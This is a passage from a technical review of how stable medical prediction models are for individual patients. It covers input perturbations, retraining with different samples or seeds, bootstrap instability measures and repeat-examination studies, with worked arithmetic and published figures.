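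Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues (2023) give an example in the journal version of the paper. If white cell counts typically vary by about 14% within a person, a patient's count of 10.8 is represented by a normal distribution with a mean of 10.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.5. About 95% of simulated counts fall between 8.0 and 13.7. This treats the one available reading as the patient's average. Two real readings differ by more, because each has its own error. Laboratories allow for this in the *reference change value*, the smallest difference between two results that probably reflects a real change.

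The 2022 experiment used blood results from 1,422 people admitted to an Italian emergency department between February and May 2020. Campagner and colleagues trained seven common types of model, including logistic regression, random forests and support vector machines, to detect COVID-19. They split the patients into thirds, trained the models on two and tested them twice on the other, first with the original values and then with a simulated redraw for each patient. They rotated the thirds and repeated the procedure 100 times.

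Every model did significantly worse on the redrawn values. The best AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random infected patient above a random uninfected one) fell from 0.87 on the original data to 0.69 on the redrawn data, and the best accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Yet the distributions of four of the most predictive measurements had hardly changed. This is possible because a distribution only shows how many patients have each value. If two patients swapped white cell counts, the distribution would stay the same, but both predictions might change.

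Training on simulated variation removed almost all of the loss. A gradient boosting model trained with 100 added noisy copies of each patient reached an AUC of 0.86 and an accuracy of 79% on redrawn data. A second remedy used algorithms that treat each patient as a distribution of possible readings. The best of these did equally well, but the weakest still lost 0.08 of AUC.

The results with noisy copies are easier to trust than those with the other remedy, in which test patients also entered the evaluation as distributions. Because the simulation gave infected and uninfected patients different amounts of variation, the width of each distribution depended on the patient's true diagnosis. A hospital wouldn't know that width before diagnosing the patient, so some of the apparent improvement may come from this leaked information.

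These are all averages over patients. The 100 rounds gave each patient 100 redraws, but a newly trained model made each prediction, so a count of flips would have mixed natural variation with instability from retraining. A pancreatic cancer study, *Development of a blood-based extracellular vesicle classifier* (2023), avoided this problem by fitting each candidate model once and then testing it on 100 altered copies of the data, with changes based on how much each blood marker varied within patients. The same runs could supply a flip rate for every patient, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. They would not cover rare large changes, because no simulated change exceeded twice the typical variation.

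Later work on sepsis found a much smaller loss but tested a different kind of change. In *Impact of analytical bias on machine learning models for sepsis prediction*, Yesil, Talli and colleagues (2025) shifted every patient's results in the same direction, as a badly calibrated instrument would. The shifts stayed within limits that laboratories accept, such as 7.7% for white cells and 6.7% for platelets. Across 26 conditions, the AUC of a support vector machine never fell below 87.8%, compared with 90.6% on the original data.

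The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 211 people the confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 75.9% to 96.6%. AUC also detects this fault poorly, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a calibration error raised everyone's predicted risk by 2 percentage points, the AUC would stay the same, but every patient up to 2 points below the decision threshold would get a different recommendation.

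### How large a realistic change is

The right amount of noise differs from one blood test to another. *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers* (2026) divides the typical variation within a person by the variation between people. In three groups of patients, this ratio was about 0.2 to 0.6 for red cell measurements such as average cell size, and about 0.7 to 1.2 for potassium, sodium, calcium and glucose. One person's potassium can therefore vary about as much as potassium varies between people.

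The usual shortcut of adding the same small noise to every standardised input can then be badly wrong. A ratio of 1 means a person's own readings have a standard deviation of about 0.7 on the standardised scale, compared with the 0.1 assumed for patient A. If both of patient A's inputs varied that much, the flip rate would be 45% instead of 17%. With the same variation, patient B's flip rate would rise from practically zero to about 2%.

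However, variation in routine records includes real changes in health, which are not perturbations. *Within-individual variation of HbA1c measurements in primary care* (2025) examines a measure of long-term blood sugar in British medical records, and its estimates include the effects of new medication, weight change and worsening diabetes. Measurements taken closer together varied more, possibly because doctors test patients with poorly controlled diabetes more often. Noise based on such records can make a model look less stable than it is. Noise based on carefully controlled studies of healthy volunteers can make a model look more stable than it is, because it leaves out much of the variation that a busy clinic adds, for example when patients forget to fast or samples wait too long for testing.

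### Blurred slides

Zhang and colleagues applied the sampling approach to images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. They trained two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on 89,996 images and tested them on 7,180. ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the clean test images correctly. They then simulated common image faults and estimated, for each image, the probability that the network would still classify it correctly. The table shows averages over images.

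| Simulated fault | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Brighter image | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Poor focus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Darker image | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Altered colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

The larger network handled poor focus and bright images better but gained almost nothing on the other faults. Zhang and colleagues do not report how strong the blur was, so a laboratory can't tell whether its own scanner ever produces blur that severe.

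Their formula counts correct answers, but their text describes the other definition of probabilistic robustness, which counts answers that stay the same when the image is altered. The two definitions can give different results only for images that the network misclassified before any alteration, so for ResNet-18 the averages can differ by at most 9.3 percentage points.

The average robustness of 40.2% under motion blur limits how many images can be highly robust, although it doesn't show how robustness varies between them. At most about 42% of images can have a robustness of 95% or higher, because a larger share would push the average above 40.2%. At least about 58% therefore fall below 95%, and the same calculation for colour saturation gives at least 19%. Identifying these images requires the individual estimates, which Zhang and colleagues must have calculated to get the averages but did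 not publish.

### X-rays with a different age or sex

A model may react to medically irrelevant features of the patient as well as to blur. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, tested this on models that detect fluid around the lungs. They trained an image generator on chest X-rays and a causal diagram of how age, sex, race, lung size and disease affect the image. The generator produces versions of a patient's X-ray that show how it might look if the patient were a different age or sex but otherwise the same.

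Each patient gets 16 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. The *counterfactually marginalised prediction* is the average of the model's 16 predictions:

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₆) / 16

Suppose the model gives a woman's original X-ray a 60% probability of fluid, and the threshold is 50%. If it gives all eight female versions 60% and all eight male versions 30%, the average is 45%. Replacing the original prediction with the average changes the model's decision from "fluid" to "no fluid", and her individual flip rate is 50%.

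Ibrahim and colleagues trained an ordinary model on X-rays from one collection and tested it on another. On average, 14.3% of the altered versions of a patient's X-ray changed the decision. Replacing the original prediction with the average prediction across versions changed the decision for 6.9% of patients.

They also tested whether the method detects deliberately added bias. When they doubled an artificial increase in the predicted log-odds for female patients, the ordinary error measure fell slightly, from 0.445 to 0.443, while the error of the averaged predictions rose from 0.612 to 0.629. Over nine such increases in bias, the ordinary measure rose in 6.3 on average, and the error averaged over all altered versions rose in 8.7.

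These flip rates depend on the generator as well as the model. If the generator removes some of the fluid when it makes a patient look younger, a changed answer would be correct, but the test would still count it as a flip. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend validating the generator separately. The method also gives equal weight to all ages from 20 to 90, so it doesn't estimate how often a 30-year-old's result would change on a repeat X-ray. It is better suited to testing whether a model relies on age or sex. For some tasks, such as predicting the risk of a future fracture, age should affect the answer, so changing it would not be a perturbation.

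### Altered records and moved thresholds

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of checks that a hospital can run on a risk model before using it. Two of the checks count flips in the model's output, each after changing something different.

The *perturbation test* alters the patients' data and keeps the decision threshold fixed. For each type of alteration, it calculates the share of patients whose decision flips, then averages these shares across types. A model passes if the average is below 5%. The *threshold test* uses the unaltered data and moves the threshold from 50% to 17 values between 10% and 90%. It reports the largest share of patients whose decision changes, and the pass mark is 10%.

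| Test data and predicted outcome | Patients tested | Perturbation test | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes 130, hospital readmission | 19,899 | 0.04% | 49.1% |
| National health survey 2024, heart disease | 1,950 | 1.1% | 22.5% |
| National health survey 2023, diabetes | 5,423 | 1.7% | 32.5% |
| Health examination survey 2021–2023, diabetes | 820 | 2.7% | 9.8% |
| Telephone survey 2024, heart disease | 8,978 | 3.6% | 64.2% |

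All five models pass the perturbation test. Four fail the threshold test, and the result for the examination survey is too close to the limit to call.

The threshold test measures the effect of a change in hospital policy. A hospital that lowers its threshold from 50% to 10% wants to flag more patients, so a changed flag doesn't mean the model is unstable. The result is still useful to a hospital that hasn't chosen a threshold, because it shows how much the flags depend on that choice.

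The two figures for Diabetes 130 are connected because small changes to the data can only flip decisions for patients whose predicted risk is near the threshold. Few patients in this group probably had a risk near 50%, and many more probably had a risk near 10%. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 10.5% and varies by about one percentage point between measurements. The decision never flips with a threshold of 50%, but it flips about 31% of the time with a threshold of 10%. A hospital that plans to flag patients at 10% therefore can't rely on the 0.04% and has to repeat the perturbation test at its own threshold.

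The 5% pass mark applies to the flip rate averaged over types of alteration, so the choice of types can decide whether a model passes. On 2,000 artificial patients, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested two strengths of random noise and two rescalings of age, by 5% and 6%. The flip rates ranged from 2.5% for one of the age changes to 10.1% for the stronger noise. The average was 6.4%, so the model failed, but it would have passed with only the age changes. They state that the score depends on the chosen alterations. They intend the random noise only as a baseline and recommend using changes that occur at the hospital, such as a switch to new diagnosis codes or different laboratory units.

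The pass mark is also an average over patients. A model's whole 95% confidence interval must lie below 5%, but a model could still pass if about 80 of the 2,000 patients flipped under every alteration and the other 1,920 never did. A score very close to zero does mean that few patients can flip under the tested changes. On Diabetes 130, 0.04% is about eight of the 19,899 patients per alteration, so at most about 32 could have flipped at all if the test used the same four alterations.

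The perturbation test can also distinguish between models with similar AUCs. Three types of model had AUCs between 0.955 and 0.963 on the artificial patients, but their average flip rates were 6.4% for gradient boosting, 2.7% for logistic regression and 1.9% for a random forest.

### Brain scans in a different order

Models that combine images with language can change their answers for reasons that don't affect a risk score, such as the order of the images. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) asked four models to distinguish glioblastoma, which starts in the brain, from brain metastases, which spread from cancer elsewhere. The models received MRI scans of 90 patients, half with each kind of tumour, and could also answer "unsure". Laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed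 every diagnosis.

Khoramfar and colleagues reversed or shuffled the image slices that make up each scan, or moved the slices showing the tumour to the beginning or end. In other tests they kept the slices in order and either named the two diagnoses in the opposite order or reworded the instructions. They ran every test on two types of scan, T1 with a contrast agent and T2, which highlights fluid. The table gives the share of patients for whom the answer changed, with T1 before the slash and T2 after.

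| Change | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL-32B | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slices reversed | 11% / 21% | 6% / 14% | 8% / 17% | 24% / 49% |
| Slices shuffled | 3% / 17% | 11% / 11% | 11% / 28% | 19% / 58% |
| Tumour slices first | 9% / 14% | 3% / 12% | 10% / 11% | 22% / 46% |
| Tumour slices last | 4% / 10% | 8% / 8% | 10% / 8% | 14% / 27% |
| Diagnoses named in opposite order | 7% / 11% | 6% / 11% | 14% / 17% | 59% / 68% |
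| Instructions reworded | 3% / 11% | 6% / 9% | 9% / 6% | 19% / 28% |

MedGemma, the only one of the four models adapted for medicine, was the least stable under every change. Naming the diagnoses in the opposite order changed its answer for most patients. Results were similar for the two models tested on a second dataset of 100 brain tumour patients. Reversing the slices changed 8% to 14% of GPT-5.4's answers and 14% to 26% of Qwen's.

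A flip can also correct a mistake, so Khoramfar and colleagues calculated a *conditional degradation rate*, the share of originally correct answers that become wrong or "unsure" after the change. When they reversed the T2 slices, MedGemma lost 17 of its 43 correct answers (39.5%), Gemini 8 of 57 (14.0%), Qwen 4 of 41 (9.8%) and GPT-5.4 3 of 47 (6.4%).

Reversing the slice order corrected ten of GPT-5.4's answers and spoiled three, which raised its accuracy from 52% to 60%. A test of accuracy alone would have recorded an improvement and missed that the diagnosis changed for 13 patients. The conditional degradation rate leaves out the ten corrected patients, so it should be reported with the flip rate. The degradation rate also counts "unsure" as a failure, though that may be the safest answer for a difficult scan.

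A single random change gives little information about a model's stability. Gemini's flip rate was 3%, 14% and 9% under three different shuffles of the T1 slices. The table shows the first figure, which makes Gemini look far steadier than the other two do. Each patient also had too few altered versions for a useful estimate of that patient's flip rate.

Khoramfar and colleagues also tested for excessive stability by removing every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, which should change the answer. A neuroradiologist who looked at 30 of these incomplete scans answered "unsure" for all of them. But on T1 scans, MedGemma still gave a tumour type for 76% of patients and Gemini for 59%. GPT-5.4 did so for 27%, or 20% when the prompt explicitly instructed it to answer "unsure" if the evidence was insufficient.

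### Wording effects and run-to-run randomness

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. A changed answer after a rewording may therefore have nothing to do with the wording. Khoramfar and colleagues set the *temperature*, which controls this randomness, to zero. This reduces the problem but may not eliminate it, since models that run on a company's servers can still vary at this setting. The researchers do not report repeating identical prompts, which would have measured the remaining variation.

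Their results still allow a rough check on how many flips are random. Run-to-run randomness should add flips to every comparison, so it probably can't explain much more than a model's lowest flip rate. For MedGemma on T1 scans, the lowest rate is 14%, so most of the 59% flip rate after swapping the diagnosis names must come from the swap. For GPT-5.4 on the same scans, the rates range from 3% to 11%, or 3 to 10 patients. Its answer flipped for only five patients (6%) when the instructions were reworded, and some of those flips could be random.

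A better test repeats both wordings many times. Suppose a model recommends a scan in 90% of runs with the doctor's original question and in 60% of runs after someone adds a typing error. If the tester runs each version once, the two answers disagree 42% of the time:

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42

But two runs of the original question already disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so a tester who ran each version once would report a flip rate of 18% even if the typing error had no effect. The fall from 90% to 60% is a better measure. With 20 runs of each version, the standard error of that difference is about 13 percentage points, so the test would usually detect a 30-point fall but not a 10-point one. The same design works for rephrased questions and irrelevant details.

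Tests of medical language models often lack these comparisons. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 690 written medical scenarios. Many had altered wording or patient demographics, missing context, or contradictory details. GPT-5, itself one of the tested models, first graded the answers from 0 to 1. Clinicians then reviewed about 10% of the answers, including all the high-risk ones.

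Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but failed at least one scenario completely, with a score of 0. GPT-5 had a similar average, 0.979, but its lowest score was 0.53. These scores support the argument that the worst result matters as well as the average, which is made by Feier and colleagues, who all work for the healthcare AI company John Snow Labs.

The altered wording may not have caused the zero, however. Feier and colleagues do not report scores for the unaltered scenarios, which may have been just as hard for the model. They also used the models' default randomness settings, so another run might have scored higher. And some of their changes are not perturbations, because they can alter the correct answer. Leaving out a patient's kidney disease, for example, can change which drug is right.

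## Refitting studies: the same patient under equally good models

Refitting studies measure how much one patient's prediction changes when researchers retrain the model on different patients or with a different random seed. This shows how reliable the prediction is, but not how sensitive it is to the input. If a hospital trained patient A's risk score on a million people, every refit would give a risk very close to 10.9%, but ordinary measurement error would still flip the decision about 17% of the time.

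A robustness radius applies to one trained model, so refitting can change it. Suppose retraining leaves both weights of that risk score unchanged but lowers everyone's log-odds by 0.15. The AUC stays the same, but Patient A's risk falls to 9.5%, the recommendation changes to "do not treat", and the radius shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05. Patient B's radius shrinks from 1.50 to 1.35.

Real networks can differ far more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy averaged 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. At one small perturbation size, a solver certified an average of 54% of the same 100 images as robust, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between networks. Part of that spread may come from the solver, which had only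 five minutes per image to find a proof.

*Revisiting Rashomon*, a 2021 comment on models that perform equally well, reports that the random seed substantially affected how sensitive medical imaging models were to camera type, even though their test performance was nearly identical.

### Four levels of stability

*Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) distinguishes four levels at which predictions can be stable. It illustrates them with a simulation in which half the population has the outcome, one predictor carries information and ten are noise. Riley and Collins trained 1,000 logistic regression models, each on a different sample of 100 people, and applied every model to the same 100,000 other people.

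| Level | What should stay stable | Variation across the 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The average predicted risk | 42% to 58% for the middle 95% of models |
| 2 | The distribution of predicted risks | Noticeably different shapes |
| 3 | The average risk in a subgroup | Mostly 10% to 30% for people with low values of the real predictor |
| 4 | One person's predicted risk | 14% to 85% for a person whose true risk was about 50% |

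A model can be stable at the upper levels and unstable at the fourth, because individual errors cancel out in an average. In this example, a sample of 385 people was enough to estimate the average risk to within 5 percentage points, but individual predictions still varied widely.

### The bootstrap procedure

Developers normally have only one dataset and don't know anyone's true risk. Riley and Collins therefore recommend *bootstrapping*, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the patients already in the dataset.

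1. Use the original model to predict the risk of every patient in the dataset.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size at random, putting each patient back after each draw.
3. Build a new model on that sample, repeating every step of the original development.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
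6. Store each patient's original prediction together with all the new ones.
7. Summarise the spread for each patient, for example by the range that holds the middle 95% of predictions.

Each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the patients and includes many others more than once, so the models differ roughly as they would if the hospital had recruited different people. If the original dataset is small or unrepresentative, the procedure can underestimate the real instability.

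Step 3 has to include choices such as tuning and data splitting, because these can cause much of the instability. Riley and Collins tested random forests on 752 patients from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks. With shallow trees, the bootstrap predictions differed from the original model's by 1.9 percentage points on average. With the software's default of unlimited depth, the difference was 4.7 points. With shallow trees but 300 patients set aside to recalibrate the model, it was 4.5 points.

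### Counting changed decisions

The *classification instability index* is the share of bootstrap models that put a patient on the other side of the decision threshold from the original model. Suppose the original model gives a patient an 11% risk and the threshold is 10%. If 70 of 200 bootstrap models give a risk below 10%, the index is 0.35, with a standard error of about 0.03.

The pairwise flip rate used by Miller and Blume instead compares the refitted models with one another. If k of B models fall below the threshold, the share of pairs that disagree is

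2k(B − k) / (B(B − 1))

For the same patient, the pairwise rate is 2 × 70 × 130 / (200 × 199) = 0.46. If 130 models had fallen below the threshold instead of 70, the pairwise rate would still be 0.46, but the index would rise to 0.65 because most refits would then disagree with the model the hospital uses.

### Flexible models, small samples and random seeds

Miller and Blume trained each type of model 100 times on simulated patients with five measurements, three of them informative. They either drew new training patients each time or kept the patients fixed and changed only the random seed. The table shows the width of the middle 95% of predictions, in percentage points, for patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%.

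| Model | 500 patients, new samples | 500 patients, new seeds | 5,000 patients, new samples | 5,000 patients, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, trained in random batches | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Logistic regression with added polynomial terms | 40.7 | 0 | 13.0 | 0 |
| One-layer neural network | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Two-layer neural network | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

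With new samples of 500 patients, ordinary logistic regression averaged 73.4% accuracy and the two-layer network 73.0%, but the network's range was almost twice as wide. Logistic regression with polynomial terms was also unstable, slightly more so than the one-layer network.

Miller and Blume describe the effect of changing only the random seed as comparable to that of new training data. Their figures support this better for large samples than for small ones. For the two-layer network, changing the seed produced 28% of the range seen with new samples at 500 patients and 60% at 5,000. For logistic regression trained in random batches, the share rose from 35% to 92%. Collecting data from more patients therefore may not help much if the training method is random.

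A wide range of predictions matters less when it lies far from the decision threshold, which was about 53% here. When the two-layer network was trained on 500 patients, its predictions for people with a true risk of 20% to 30% spanned 41 percentage points, but only 2% of model pairs disagreed about the decision. For people with a true risk of 40% to 50%, 40% of pairs disagreed, compared with 30% for ordinary logistic regression.

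### The heart-attack data

The GUSTO-I dataset has 40,830 patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, fitted a logistic regression model to all the patients and then to a random 500 of them. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the bootstrap predictions ranged from about 15% to 25% with the full data and from about 0% to 80% with the small sample.

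The AUC did not reveal this. It was 0.80 for the model fitted to the full sample and 0.82 for the one fitted to the small sample, and 95% of the small sample's bootstrap models had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.82. At a 10% threshold, some patients in the small sample with a predicted risk of 20% had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the threshold under another model.

Miller and Blume used the same trial with a threshold of about 7%. Neural networks again gave wider ranges than logistic regression, but much of the variation was among high-risk patients whose predictions were far above the threshold. A patient whose prediction varies between 30% and 60% gets the same recommendation every time, though the variation would still matter to a family asking about the chance of survival.

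### Effective sample size

A doctor may find it easier to explain uncertainty as a number of patients. The *effective sample size* is the number of similar patients whose observed outcomes would give an equally precise estimate of the risk. If p is the predicted risk, the average outcome of N such patients has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Setting this equal to the variance of the patient's prediction across bootstrap models gives

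N = p(1 − p) / variance of the prediction

For a patient whose predicted risk is 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across models, the effective sample size N is 0.09/0.0009 = 100. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, extended this measure to machine learning. They trained five models on the 23,034 American patients in GUSTO-I. All five had AUCs of 0.82 or 0.83 on patients from other countries.

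| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest for any patient |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 |
| Elastic net (a penalised regression) | 1,930 | 59 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 353 | 3 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 |

With an effective sample size of 4, a predicted risk of 7% has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Thomassen and colleagues left the random forest at its default settings. Tuning might have improved its results, since it made a large difference in Riley and Collins's experiment. Logistic regression has the highest median effective sample size, but the effective sample size for the worst-served patient is larger under the elastic net.

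A high effective sample size can also mislead. Under logistic regression, some patients had effective sample sizes above 60,000, more than the whole dataset. These patients had extremely low predicted risks. For a given uncertainty in the log-odds, the formula gives an effective sample size about nine times as large at a risk of 1% as at 10%. The formula also assumes that the model is correct, and patients count as similar based only on the measurements in the model. Thomassen and colleagues imagine a patient asking "but were any of them women?" after hearing the number.

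The calculation can run at the bedside if developers export the bootstrap models together with the main one. Each new patient then gets a prediction from every model, and the hospital needs no access to the training data.

### Different methods on the same patients

Predictions can vary even more when developers choose different methods. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, trained five types of model on 6,087 people with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. The AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84. One patient's predicted risk was 1.1% under logistic regression, 1.2% under a neural network, 2.8% under a penalised regression and 10% under a support vector machine. The first two predictions are below the 2% threshold for suspecting a clot, and the last two are above it.

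Logistic regression and the neural network both had an AUC of 0.84, but logistic regression detected 98% of clots and the network only 82%. Yusufujiang and colleagues attribute the difference to patients near the threshold. They describe both models as well calibrated, but their figures imply that about 5% of the patients whose risk the network put below 2% had a clot. Either the network underestimated these patients' risk, or the classification used a threshold other than 2%. The difference in detection is therefore weak evidence that two well-calibrated models disagree.

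Choices about the data can matter as much as the type of model. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* estimates that 3.8 million people in England could be misclassified as needing statins, depending on the model. Most of the difference came from whether the model included the long-term trend in cardiovascular disease. Standard performance measures did not reveal the problem.

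### Robustness quantification

*Robustness quantification* measures how far a model's learned probabilities can shift before one patient's prediction changes. It is like a robustness radius, but it measures distance between models instead of inputs. Detavernier and De Bock (2025) introduced it in *Robustness quantification* for classifiers that learn how common each combination of diagnosis and patient features is, then predict the most probable diagnosis given a patient's features.

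Suppose we replace a share ε of the learned probabilities with any others, chosen to do the most damage. If d is the gap between the probabilities of the two leading combinations, the smallest share that can change the prediction is

ε = d / (1 + d)

If 3% of all patients have a common set of features and the disease, and 1% have the same features without the disease, the model predicts disease with 75% confidence, and ε is 0.02/1.02, or about 2%. For a rare set of features, the two figures might be 0.099% and 0.001%. The model is then 99% confident, but ε is only about 0.1%. A small error in the learned probabilities could overturn this prediction, because the model assigns so little probability to patients with these features.

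On artificial data, the method continued to identify unreliable predictions when training samples were small or came from a different population, while the usual uncertainty measures got worse. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) then tested several versions on 11 benchmark datasets, discarding the 90% of predictions that each measure ranked least reliable and checking the accuracy of the rest. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier, the remaining predictions were 93.1% accurate with the best robustness measure and 92.5% with the best uncertainty measure. For generative forests, a type of tree-based model, the same uncertainty measure did better than the best robustness measure, at 91.7% against 90.5%.

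The main advantage of robustness quantification is that it needs no retraining, whereas that uncertainty measure requires a set of refitted models. But *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that robustness quantification gives only the shift a prediction could withstand, regardless of how much uncertainty there actually is. An ε of 2% is reassuring only if the model's real error is likely to be smaller.

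### Does instability matter once the model is fixed?

Differences between refits matter even though a hospital deploys only one model, because that model is one of the possible refits and the hospital can't tell whether it got a good one. In the simulation by Riley and Collins, equally well-built models predicted risks from 14% to 85% for a person whose true risk was about 50%. The models at the two extremes were wrong by about 35 percentage points, and a hospital that kept using one of them would repeat the same error.

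Considering the alternative models can also change the recommendation. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation gives 5.1%, but the average over bootstrap models is 4.7%, which favours not having one. They also suggest that when a patient's predictions split about 60 to 40 across the threshold, the doctor might seek more information before acting. The patient with an index of 0.35 is close to that split.

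The objection is much stronger for certificates. A proof that no 5 mmHg change flips this patient's decision under the deployed model remains valid until the hospital retrains, whatever other models predict. Choosing a training seed because it gave the most certified test images is less safe than relying on such a proof. Le and Cao counted the certified images in each half of their test sets. Across seeds, the correlation between the two counts was at least 0.97 for digits but as low as 0.31 for photographs of the surface of Mars, so a seed that does well on test images may lose its advantage on new patients. A hospital avoids this problem by computing a certificate for each patient as they arrive.

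Instability may also be acceptable when the goal is to improve population health. Riley, Pate and colleagues note that giving statins to everyone with a predicted risk above 10% could reduce cardiovascular disease overall, even if another model would have selected somewhat different people.

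## Repeat examinations and deployed systems

The most direct test of realistic input change is to examine the same patient twice within a few minutes. The second examination includes whatever variation the clinic produces, while a simulation relies on someone's estimate of how much the light, the focus or the patient's position varies. The disease will not have changed in that time, so the difference between the two images is a perturbation.

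*Repeatability* is how well results agree when the same operator repeats the examination with the same device, and *reproducibility* is how well they agree when the operator or device changes. If only reproducibility is poor, training the operators or standardising the equipment may help. If repeatability is poor, the same nurse using the same camera gets different results for the same patient, and the model or the imaging method needs work.

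### How overall agreement hides individual patients

Suppose two photographs of the same patient lead to the same result 90% of the time. This could happen if every patient had a 5.3% chance of an unusual result on each photograph, since the two results would then differ 10% of the time (2 × 0.053 × 0.947). It could also happen if 80% of patients always got the same result and the other 20% had an even chance of either result on each photograph.

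Two examinations per patient can't separate these cases, because 10% of pairs disagree in both cases. A third examination doesn't help, because 15% of patients would have mixed results in both. After ten examinations, 42% of patients would have mixed results in the first case and 20% in the second. Finding the coin-toss patients therefore requires examining each person many times and reporting the results patient by patient.

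### Early studies of repeat photographs

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) tested neural networks that distinguished melanoma from harmless moles about as well as dermatologists did. One test set, from a remote skin clinic for US veterans, had several photographs of each of 79 lesions. For 24 lesions (30%), the main model classified at least one photograph as melanoma and at least one as harmless. With only 79 lesions, the true rate could plausibly be from 21% to 41%.

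Clinics often photograph a lesion from several angles and at several magnifications, so the 30% probably includes larger changes than a strict repeat would. Young and colleagues also simulated changes to single photographs by rotating or mirroring them and adjusting the brightness and contrast. These changes flipped the decision for 16 of 101 lesions (16%) in the same test set, about half the rate for real photographs. The median change in the predicted probability of melanoma across three test sets was only 1.4 percentage points, so the typical change was a poor indication of how often decisions flipped.

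In *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022) measured repeatability in four imaging tasks and tried to improve it. *Monte Carlo dropout* runs a network several times, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off, and averages the predictions. The table shows how often two-class models gave different classifications to images of the same patient from the same visit.

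| Task | Disagreement, ordinary model | Disagreement, averaged model | Accuracy, ordinary and averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee arthritis | 5% | 2% | 95%, 95% |
| Precancer of the cervix | 23% | 13% | 73%, 75% |
| Breast density | 22% | 19% | 84%, 85% |
| Eye disease in premature babies | 31% | 25% | 81%, 85% |

The knee task had only one real image per knee, so its "repeat" was a mirror image of the original. The three tasks with real repeats had far higher disagreement rates, although they may also have been harder. The eye task included views of the eye that the model had not seen in training.

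In one extreme case, a model gave precancer scores of 0.01 and 0.98 to two photographs of the same precancerous cervix taken on the same day.

Averaging takes little compute, since Lemay and colleagues found no further gain after about 20 runs, but it doesn't always help. They also trained models to predict severity as a number, which they converted into disease grades. For the eye disease of premature babies, averaging raised this model's disagreement rate from 16% to 47% and lowered its accuracy from 86% to 79%. This study and Young and colleagues' study both tested research models of their time, so their rates aren't estimates for products in use now.

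Repeat examinations can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model classifies two photographs of each of 100 patients, its two answers disagree for 20 patients, and 85% of the 200 answers are right. If there are only two possible diagnoses, each disagreeing pair contains exactly one wrong answer, which accounts for 20 of the 30 errors. The other ten come from five patients whose answers are both wrong, and the repeat test counts these patients as stable. For the 20 patients with mixed answers, the test shows that one answer is wrong but not which one. If there are more than two possible diagnoses, both answers may be wrong.

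### Precision studies of two eye-screening products

IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018 and requires makers of such systems to provide data on variation between users and cameras. The authorisation file, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes a *precision study*, which measures repeatability and reproducibility. The study included 24 patients, 12 with more than mild disease and 12 without. Three operators used two cameras of the same model to examine every patient ten times, with at least 15 minutes between examinations.

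IDx-DR rejected five of the 240 sets of images, all from one patient, because of poor quality. The remaining 235 results were consistent for every patient except one, who got nine negatives and one positive. The file reports 99.6% agreement, but the same data support lower figures.

| What to count | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Results that match the patient's usual result | 234 of 235 (99.6%) |
| Pairs of results from one patient that match | 1,036 of 1,045 (99.1%) |
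| Patients whose results all match | 23 of 24 (95.8%) |
| Patients whose results all match, if a refusal counts as a different result | 22 of 24 (91.7%) |

One patient's unstable results barely change the first figure. If the patient with one odd result had instead received five positives and five negatives, the figure would still have been 97.9%.

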